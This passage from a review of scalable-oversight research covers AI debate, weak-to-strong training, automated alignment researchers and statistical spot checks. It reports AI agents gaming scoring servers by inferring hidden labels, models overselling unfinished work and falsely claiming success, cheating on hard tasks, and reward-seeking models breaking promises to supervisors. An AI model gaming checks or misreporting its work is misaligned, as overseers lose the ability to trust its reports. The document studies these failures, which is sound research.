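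Elasky and colleagues think that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims for itself. Their transcript analysis supports the second condition. In the three successful pairings, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of its correct debate verdicts. The smaller gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate, where it tended to summarise the critic's view. Raw differences in ability don't explain where debate helped. On code, the debaters were 8.5 points better than the judge in the successful pairing and 13.2 points better in one of the pairings where debate failed.

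The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing results from only five pairings, so they present it as a hypothesis. But it fits the results with people, who also lost accuracy when they relied on an AI's verdict instead of checking its evidence.

In 94 to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals. Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from a single critique, at least when a judge is labelling answers. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended within three points of the critic's own, so the critic's mistakes, which were mostly failures to object to wrong answers, became the new limit on the judge's performance.

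Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the resulting labels. Kenton and colleagues did use debate in training in a 2026 experiment, and reported in the paper's title that this reduced reward hacking. AI arguments have helped people less consistently. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants who read two AI arguments for opposite verdicts did no better than unaided participants. Palod and colleagues had better results with arguments for and against exam answers.

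### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate depends on the honest side being able to show where an argument goes wrong. The *obfuscated arguments* problem arises when it cannot. Suppose a debater defends a cost estimate with a chain of 1,000 steps, each of which looks 99.9% likely to be right. The opponent has good reason to think the total is wrong but cannot find the faulty step without an infeasible amount of work. Any step the judge inspects will probably be sound. The opponent can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that was correct.

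In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* as a reply. One player, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true and does not have to name the false one. The prover may then dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. A prover that doesn't know where the mistake is has no reliable way to choose which estimate to dispute.

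In the example, the estimator could give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If mistakes in the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. That gives the judge a reason to doubt the conclusion even if the estimator hasn't found the mistake.

The proof that honesty wins requires a stable conclusion, one that small changes in the estimates do not overturn. The cost estimate is not stable. If each step were 99.99% likely to be right, the whole chain would hold about 90% of the time, but few estimators could reliably tell 99.99% from 99.9%. The protocol is therefore better suited to arguments in which many pieces of evidence support a conclusion than to long chains in which every step must hold.

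Elasky and colleagues say that the obfuscation problem does not apply directly to their experiments, which use a different form of debate. Their tasks also favoured critics, because a single input that makes a program fail proves it wrong. A critic of a plan for a city's water supply, or of a long chain of scientific reasoning, may have no such short proof to show the judge.

### How far help moves the limit

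On this evidence, AI help extends human judgement but does not remove its limits. People with help found flaws they would otherwise have missed and answered questions they would otherwise have got wrong. But in every one of the controlled experiments, the truth was already available from a careful rater, an answer key, a program's tests or the person who had planted the flaw. The experiments therefore show that help brings people closer to what experts or machines could already establish. There is also little reason to expect help to keep pace with more capable systems automatically, since Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight becomes less successful in all four of their games as the capability gap between the overseen system and its overseer grows.

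Developers who want to use aided judgements as gold labels also need to know how often those judgements are wrong. They can test this by planting flaws, even ones an unaided grader would miss, because whoever planted a flaw knows where it is. A developer could put 200 planted errors among ordinary outputs, count how many the aided graders caught, and repeat the test whenever the policy or the critic changed.

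Tests with planted errors measure graders only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were, on average, harder to spot and more serious than ChatGPT's own mistakes, and they suggest training models to plant more realistic ones. If a model planted a bug too subtle for any person to understand, the developers could still confirm it by running the program and seeing it fail. If it planted an equally subtle flaw in a summary of an accident inquiry, they would have to rely on the model's claim that it was a flaw.

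## Training on answers people can check

The second optimistic reply is that what a model learns from the cases people can judge may carry over to the rest, so nobody would have to judge the hard outputs. A large model already knows much from pretraining on text, so the labels may only need to show it which of its abilities to use. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reason that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code follows the user's instructions. If so, a few correct labels, or many flawed ones, might be enough to draw that knowledge out.

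### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They trained the small model on true labels and had it label fresh examples, which it sometimes got wrong. They trained the large model, the student, on those weak labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels, to find the best it could do. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, compares the three results:

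PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model answers 60% of test questions correctly, the large model trained on true labels answers 80%, and the student answers 75%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would score 60% and have a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing used to train them varied by up to a factor of ten million. On 22 language tasks, such as classifying sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as able as the much older GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, though students could recover more than 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students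 usually recovered around 10% and almost never more than 20%. RLHF depends on this last task, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

They also tried encouraging the student to be confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly reduced the performance of smaller students, and none of their methods worked in every setting.

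It is surprising that a student can outdo its supervisor, since with unlimited data it would learn to copy every mistake. The students did copy some mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the students, the students' accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before they had seen all the data once. But larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did.

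This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human supervisors. A large model has had little practice at predicting a small model's errors, while a model trained on human writing has had a great deal of practice at predicting what people think and say. Copying the supervisor, the human simulator's mistake in the vault puzzle, may therefore be easier when the supervisor is a person. Burns and colleagues name this as one way their setup may overstate how well the method works. Another is that the training text already contained people's answers to similar tasks, and knowledge nobody has written down may be harder to draw out. Theorists are still working out why the method succeeds when it does. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that existing explanations usually give the student some structural advantage over its teacher, and examines whether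 the student needs one.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Another approach is to train only on easy questions with correct labels. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using questions from school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and school arithmetic. They mostly used Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and often gave it only eight or ten worked examples.

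Their measure resembles PGR but uses the strong model's score before it has seen any labels as the floor. If the large model in the example above already answered 74% of questions correctly without training, the weak labels added one point out of a possible six. By this measure the method recovers 0.17 of the gap, though its PGR is 0.75. Hase and colleagues report that in their experiments an untrained strong model would greatly outperform a trained weak one, so a high PGR can partly reflect what the strong model could already do without the weak labels.

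Even measured from the stricter baseline, training on easy questions usually recovered 70 to 100% of the improvement from training on hard ones. The share fell when the difference in difficulty was large. On college-level questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74%, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, models trained on the easy questions did better on hard questions than models trained on the hard ones.

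*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) applied the same idea to the reward model. The researchers trained one on people's labels for competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used it to score solutions at levels 4 and 5. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained against this reward model solved 34.0% of a 500-problem test set. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% when the reward model picked the best of 1,024 attempts. The reward model was therefore of some use on problems harder than those people had labelled, which the researchers could check because competition problems have answer keys.

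Hase and colleagues could test only on questions that people had already labelled reliably. They warn that the results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort could label accurately, such as unsolved scientific ones. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before.

### Tests designed to be harder

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that plain weak-to-strong training fails when the data shift, often leaving the strong model worse than its weak supervisors. Their method, which learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, beat the alternatives by over 30% on shifted data. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate whether the strong model already knows the answer. The classifier was trained only on school science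 questions but worked "to a degree" on other subjects and harder questions.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test sets make these methods look better than they are. In a typical test set, nothing stands out to the model more than truth does, right and wrong answers are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built test sets that each lacked one of these properties. They then tested methods that use no labels, and a probe trained on very easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

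In one set, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, while adding stray punctuation to one solution usually lowered it by less than five. Another set used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. The prompt asked whether each statement was true, but nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. A model that follows what somebody believes when asked what is true is uncomfortably close to the human simulator.

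The methods also struggled on the other datasets. In one test by Canavan and colleagues, the training data was computer commands, 99 or 100% of them harmless, and the methods had to rank harmless commands above malicious ones. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't train on those commands, achieved an AUC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. When the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no correct label, every method was roughly as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. Combining methods only partly helped.

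Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training or any other method that retrains the whole model, so Burns and colleagues' results may hold up better. But Canavan and colleagues' main worry applies to those methods too. They could see the failures because they had the true labels. Without those labels, a method's flaws "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

### Nine agents and a score

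In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which AI agents did the weak-to-strong research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to pick the better of two chat answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

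Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours in total. They reached a PGR of 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and all nine shared a forum and their code. A server scored their predictions against true labels they could not see. When the researchers left out the starting directions, the agents soon converged on the same few ideas and reached a PGR a little under three times the human figure.

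Several of the winning methods use the student's own knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust. One, which reached 0.75, measures how well each label fits the student's internal representations of the training examples, for instance by checking whether the most similar examples have the same label. It then trains on the half of the examples whose labels fit best. Another, which reached 0.93, rewards the student for confident answers that stay the same when the two chat replies swap places.

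The 0.97 is probably too high. As Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their scores on the test itself. Better evidence comes from applying two of the best methods to checking mathematics solutions and computer code, where the researchers could adjust settings but not the methods. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the same experiment, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

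Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and data about which chat answers are more helpful. It improved the result by half a point, within the noise. They suspect they read out the model's preferences too crudely, by asking for a single letter, A or B. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had "vanished in production". Both it and Anthropic's shorter account describe the method as the agents' best, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method at that scale, and one failed attempt with another method is weak evidence about whether it would work.

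The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it had the student ignore the supervisor and choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some trained from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out the true labels by changing one prediction at a time, since the score goes up only if the new answer is correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them, though limiting the number of submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours.

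The tricks also affect what can be inferred from checkable cases. To catch methods that worked only on familiar material, the researchers had set aside different test data, such as problems from other mathematics competitions and harder programming tasks. Methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data still passed these tests, presumably because the new data had the same patterns. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend trying each method on entirely new datasets.

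They also worry about valid methods that people cannot follow. So far, they say, understanding and checking the agents' ideas has taken them far less time than inventing the ideas would have. But they expect that rewarding agents only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, which they call "alien science", and they suggest training the agents to be legible. The original problem returns here at the level of methods, because people who choose methods by score alone are trusting the score as a proxy for soundness, and they can't check that proxy unless they can judge the methods themselves.

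### Ten measurable failures

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and inventing claims that a source does not support. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and tried to improve a model's results on three to five public tests at once.

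Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The best methods closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (reward hacking, in which a model games its stated goal). They also beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a test that the agents never saw, and kept that advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They helped with almost every fault in separate audits, where an automated investigator talks with the model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Optimising on only one test did not give results that generalised.

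Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably improved it.

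Elsewhere in the paper, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 (158 against 156 on a general index of capability). With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap in an automated audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's result is less impressive than it looks because it had been optimising against that same audit and the difference in capability was small.

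Chen and colleagues took more precautions than the earlier experiment did. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and another model checked the paper against the code. A later search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

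They chose these faults partly because public tests exist for them, and they note that no such test exists for research problems such as scalable oversight and eliciting a model's hidden knowledge. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argued in 2026 that automating such research can be dangerous because the people judging it may let mistakes through.

### Choosing a method without the answers

Jan Leike, who worked on the weak-to-strong experiments at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) that he cares most about "fuzzy tasks", which may have no single crisp answer. His examples include deciding which of two replies is better and whether a person came to harm during an AI agent's long series of actions. A crisp task, by contrast, has an outcome that anyone can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests. Weak-to-strong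 research becomes crisp once somebody has the true labels and can calculate a PGR.

Anthropic hopes that work on tasks with checkable answers will help with tasks that are harder to check. If agents discover weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train models to evaluate fuzzier work, such as how well a model plans a research project. The best argument for this plan is that people already choose methods by testing them where they can measure the results. Developers would also be applying a training method to new tasks, and the method may generalize better than any model trained with it. Burns and colleagues offer some support, since they developed their methods without using GPT-4 or about half of the language tasks, and the methods still worked on both.

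These studies used true labels at nearly every stage. Burns and colleagues trained the weak supervisors on them and repeatedly checked the students against them while improving their methods. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment added about 0.15 to the PGR, but identifying that moment required the true labels. Anthropic's agents had a score to guide each new attempt. Without an answer key, developers would have to choose a method based on its results elsewhere. The transfer test shows how that could go wrong. Both of Anthropic's methods did well on chat and mathematics, but one made the student worse on code. If code had been the subject with no key, developers could not have learned this from the chat and mathematics scores.

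Good evidence that methods carry over would come from researchers who fixed a method and all its settings in advance, ran it once on many new kinds of task with the answers locked away, and reported every result. Even twenty successes out of twenty would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and that bound would apply only to kinds of task like those tested. Some of the tasks should therefore differ from the development tasks as much as fuzzy work does. It would also help to use people as the weak supervisors, since their mistakes may be easy for a strong model to copy. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders supervise today's strongest models. They also ask whether a reward model trained on weak labels would hold up when a policy is optimised hard against it, which they did not test. A high PGR shows that a proxy ranks ordinary answers well, but the proxies in Gao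 and colleagues' experiments also did that before the policies came to exploit their flaws.

The most valuable tests would use tasks where the model is better than people and the correct answer does not depend on human judgement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes one such task, identifying an author's gender from a writing sample. Models are far better at this than people, and the correct answer is a fact about the author. A model trained on labels it had generated itself did significantly better than one trained on human labels. This is only one clearly defined task, but researchers could add others by having models predict the results of experiments before anyone has run them. Carrying out a research plan would show whether it succeeded, but not whether a better plan had been available.

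## Spot checks on the outputs people can still judge

People who use a trained policy can also inspect its outputs directly, however it was trained. The department that receives four hundred summaries a day could draw some at random, have careful readers judge the ones they can, and treat the result as a guide to the rest. Auditors sample invoices in the same way, but they can check any invoice they draw, while the department's readers can judge only some of the summaries.

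### What 300 clean checks establish

Suppose readers judge 300 randomly drawn checkable summaries and find no failures. If the true failure rate among checkable summaries were p, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. The department can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails on fewer than 1% of its checkable summaries. If readers miss some failures, the department can still calculate a bound, as long as someone has measured what share they miss. For example, if readers catch 80% of failures, the bound rises to 0.99% / 0.8, or about 1.2%.

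Now suppose that 40% of the summaries are uncheckable, perhaps because the reports rest on engineering calculations that nobody in the department can follow. Writing c for the failure rate on checkable summaries and h for the rate on the others,

overall failure rate = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × h

The sample limits c to 0.99% but puts no limit on h, which could be as high as 100%. The bound on the whole is therefore 0.6 × 0.99% + 0.4 × 100%, or about 40.6%. More checking would barely lower it, since 3,000 clean checks would reduce the bound on c to 0.1% but leave the bound on the whole just over 40%.

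Nobody expects a policy to fail on every summary that people can't judge. But any figure lower than 40.6% depends on an assumption about h, and the result is sensitive to that assumption:

| Assumed limit on the uncheckable failure rate | Bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| Same as the checkable rate | 1.0% |
| 5 times the checkable rate | 2.6% |
| 10 times the checkable rate | 4.6% |
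| None | 40.6% |

### The similarity assumption

The assumption is that, for a given policy and stream of tasks, h is at most r times c, for some value of r that people have reason to believe. In the simplest version, r is 1. Spot checks cannot support any value of r, because r concerns the outputs that readers had to leave out of the sample.

An r of 1 is implausible if uncheckable tasks are harder, since even a scrupulous expert makes more mistakes on harder work. The more defensible claim is about conduct. A summary does the most damage when it is wrong and the policy presents it as sound, so

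hidden failure rate = share wrong × share of wrong summaries presented as sound

A defender of spot checks can grant that the policy is wrong more often on harder work and still argue that it presents the same share of its wrong summaries as sound. Suppose it is wrong on 5% of checkable summaries and 25% of uncheckable ones, and in both groups it presents a fifth of its wrong summaries as sound and flags the rest as doubtful. Hidden failures then make up 1% of the checkable summaries and 5% of the others, so r, the ratio of the two rates, is 5. The department would still need a separate estimate of how often the policy is wrong on hard work.

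A model can often tell which of its outputs people are able to check, because a request that comes with a set of tests, or that asks for a single number, looks different from a request to assess the quality of an argument. Training could tie different habits to those features without the model having any notion of deceiving people. If the model could not tell the two kinds of output apart, it could not treat them differently, and its conduct should be similar on both, since the same parameters produce every output.

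### Overselling on work that is hard to check

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this kind of difference in detail. Working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he found that the models often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, unlike ordinary programming, or hard to check with a program.

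Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks concurrently. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model wrote in its report that it had kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not. Another time, a model merging several solutions to a problem failed to point out that one of them got its high score by cheating, though it said so at once when he asked. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very hard tasks that had no clean automatic score.

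Greenblatt calls the pattern *apparent-success-seeking*, a fairly general tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. He suspects it comes from habits that were rewarded in training, and he does not think the models intend sabotage. He mostly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If a grader cannot easily verify the work, an answer that skips the hardest part without saying so may score better than one that attempts it and visibly fails. He noticed that the models tended to skip the hardest parts.

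This is one experienced user's account, and he acknowledges its limits. He often runs models unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the edge of their ability, and he expects people who work closely with a model on routine programming to see much less of this behaviour. His hard-to-check tasks were also long, difficult and unusual, and any of those features might explain it. He also caught the failures he describes, so those outputs could be checked, even if it took a lot of effort. Concluding that outputs nobody can check are even worse is therefore an extrapolation, as is concluding from good spot checks that they are fine.

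### Counting false claims of success

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study inspired by Greenblatt's post, looked for apparent-success-seeking in records of real coding sessions. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. At that rate, a random sample of 300 sessions would almost certainly include some overselling, so spot checks would reveal the problem. According to the study, its results should not be used to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The overall rate of overselling also does not show whether it was more common where the work was harder to check.

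*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares what AI agents said they had done with a record of what they did. In one set of simulations, agents handled customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and a program checked whether the company's database ended in the correct state. There were 1,730 failures. In the airline and shop simulations, where only the agent could change the records, it falsely claimed success in 45% and 48% of failures. In the telecoms simulation, where the simulated customer could also act and check the result, it did so in 3%.

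The difference is striking, and Greenblatt's account predicts its direction. But only one simulation was of the second kind, with 15 false claims, and telecoms tasks may differ from the others in many ways. Advani presents the finding as an observation and leaves the cause open. A program could also check every one of these tasks, so the comparison concerns whether somebody within the task could check the agent's work, not whether people could judge it at all.

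A second set of simulations gave mixed evidence. Agents based on older models, including GPT-4o, did chores in simulated personal apps and then recorded "success" or "fail". In 1,879 failed runs with such a record, they wrote "success" 75.8% of the time. The rate was 94.5% for the music app and 65.2% for the shopping app, where an order that was never placed is harder to hide. But false claims were most common on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%, and least common on the hardest, at 70.1%. Agents tended to declare success on the easy tasks after doing very little. If false claims were generally more common on easy tasks, a sample of easy work would overestimate the share of failures that a policy hides on hard work, which is safer than underestimating it.

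Advani also tested whether monitors could spot false claims without the database. Language models acting as judges did little better than chance on the customer-service records, with an AUC below 0.65 whatever the model or instructions, because confident closing messages misled them. A much simpler program, trained on records that Advani had labelled using the database, reached about 0.83 on new tasks from the same simulations. Its AUC fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline records and tested on the shop's, or the reverse, so the signs of a false claim carried over only partly, even though agents do similar work in both businesses.

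Difficulty itself affects how some models behave. *SysAdmin* (2026), which tests whether models seek power while doing other work, found power-seeking in 1.0% of runs of five turns or fewer and 8.7% of runs of 16 to 20 turns. The rise was clear in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 but not in four other models. Specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but defeats its purpose, rose from 1.9% to 5.0% between the easiest and hardest groups, though its correlation with the number of turns was close to zero. The number of turns is a rough measure of difficulty, and a long task may be fully checkable. Still, the results suggest that some models' good behavior on short tasks is a poor guide to their behavior on long ones.

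### Models that follow the grader

A model could behave differently across the two groups if it cares about what its grader rewards and its beliefs about the grader vary between settings. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied this tendency, which they call *reward-seeking*. They measure it by how far a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

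Like the two reporters in the vault puzzle, a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer look the same wherever grader and developer agree. So Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained one copy on these documents and the other on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only the preferences and never showed a model acting on them. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

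grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it − rate when the leadership wants it and the grader wants the opposite

There is a second authority because, in early trials with only one, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted what that authority wanted, so a change in behaviour was not enough to tell whom they were trying to please.

The researchers applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early to late in a reinforcement-learning run for capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour on choices of coding style grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

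They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and it could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards honesty produced most of the difference between the two conditions. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

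The researchers checked the method on models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. In the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap on a point of coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

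Spot checks could mislead people if a model believes that graders want honesty on tasks people can check and apparent completion elsewhere. Such a model could pass every check and behave quite differently on the rest. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, and they limit their claims to the inputs they tested. Those were mostly short programming tasks, and they did not compare tasks that people can check with tasks that people can't. They also studied only one training run, before any safety training, and they acknowledge that training on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. The study shows that a capable model's honesty can depend heavily on what it believes about grading. It is still an open question whether released models hold different beliefs about checkable and uncheckable work.

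### The case that the bad habits are reflexes

Some users and researchers doubt that released models pursue a grader's approval in this flexible way during ordinary work. They think the failings users complain about are closer to reflexes, like a model's stock phrases. On this view, training rewarded certain behaviors so uniformly that the model now repeats them everywhere, even where they annoy the user and gain it nothing. A model pursuing reward would stop overselling once the user made clear that it was unwelcome, whereas a model acting on reflex would continue.

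This would be good news for spot checks, because a reflex that appears on all tasks also appears on easy ones, where people can see it, count it and train it away. The high rate of false claims on Advani's easiest tasks fits this view. So does a finding in *why do models task game* that models which cheat more in long tasks also tend to make up plausible answers more often when asked impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. Anyone who knows the tool is fictitious can catch the made-up answer, so this easy check gives some information about cheating in long tasks, which is harder to detect. The paper also notes that models often misrepresent what they did when their written reasoning shows no sign of planning to. A typical line there is an innocent remark about summarising the work.

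The correlation is still useful for ranking models, so a buyer choosing between two could reasonably prefer the one that invents fewer answers. But it does not give the value of r, because it would be just as strong if every model in the comparison cheated five times as often on uncheckable work.

A reflex may also depend on features of the task, and those features may go together with being hard to check. The late overselling that Greenblatt saw in Opus 4.6 tended to begin after the model had read and written around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, which a sample of short tasks would never reach. He shares much of the reflex view, since he attributes most of the behaviour to heuristics and motivated reasoning. But while he gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced on tasks like his own, he thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks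 where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. If he is right, correcting the habit where people can see it would make the sample look better and leave h about the same.

### Tests with hidden or delayed answers

Researchers can test the assumption on tasks that look uncheckable to the policy but for which the researchers have hidden answers. The cleanest version would give the policy two copies of each task, one with signs that somebody can verify the result, such as a set of tests, and one without. The researchers would score both results against the hidden answer and count how often the policy presented a wrong result as sound. Because the copies are equally difficult, any consistent difference would come from the signs.

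A large difference would take relatively few tasks to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hidden failures from 1% to 10%, researchers would need about 100 tasks of each kind. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140 of each.

Researchers have already run parts of this design. Questions about fictitious tools have a hidden answer, since any confident instructions must be wrong. Impossible programming tasks work the same way. Greenblatt reports from Anthropic's documentation that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of them even with clear instructions not to. Advani's agents also faced a database check that their conversations did not reveal. None of these studies gave the same tasks with and without signs of checking, so none isolates the effect of checkability.

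Greenblatt's experience suggests another version. He asked a model to show him part of a dataset it had built, and it presented the sample without mentioning that some of the questions gave away a step of their own solution. When he asked if there were any issues, it immediately named the fault. Researchers could plant faults in many datasets, ask a model for a general inspection, and then ask it directly about problems. If the model mentions a fault only when asked directly, it was able to find it, so counting these faults would separate poor conduct from poor ability.

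All such tests fail if the policy recognises them. Højmark and colleagues found that when they stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models identified the conflict as a test and chose the side they thought the evaluators wanted. This was one reason they instilled the beliefs through training. They did not apply the method to open research questions, but in principle it could work there too. One copy of a model would be trained to believe that graders can verify answers to such questions, and another that they can't. Both would then do the same research tasks with hidden answers.

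Passing tests of this kind would lower the department's bound without any assumption about r, but only for the outputs the tests represent. Suppose tasks with hidden answers fairly represented half of the uncheckable summaries, and the policy passed 300 of them without a failure. The bound on the overall rate would then fall from 40.6% to only about 20.8%, because the other half could still fail every time. The confidence in both bounds together would be at least 90% instead of 95%. Fair representation is hard to achieve because somebody was able to establish the hidden answers, and the summaries that matter most may be those for which nobody could.

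The department could avoid this difficulty by asking the policy for estimates that nobody can yet judge, such as the final cost of a half-built tunnel, sealing them, and scoring them when the accounts come in. The policy could not recognise these as questions with known answers, because the answers would not exist yet. But the tunnel might take six years to finish, and by then the department would probably be using a different policy. Some of the policy's work would never be scored, because no later event settles whether a summary left out the right things.

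## AI mathematics in 2026: proofs checked by computer before people understood them

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in computer-readable form, whether or not any mathematician understands the argument. In 2026, AI systems began producing proofs of long-standing open problems faster than people could read them, and a computer's check was often the main reason to believe a result. Computer-checked proofs can therefore serve as the kind of answer key that the experiments with human graders lacked.

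### What Lean checks

Most of these checks use Lean, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains how it works. A person or a machine states a theorem in Lean's language and writes a proof, usually as a list of commands called tactics. Lean uses the commands to build a single object, the proof term, and a small trusted part of the program, the *kernel*, checks that this term proves the theorem. However many mistakes a language model makes while writing tactics, a sound kernel will reject any faulty step.

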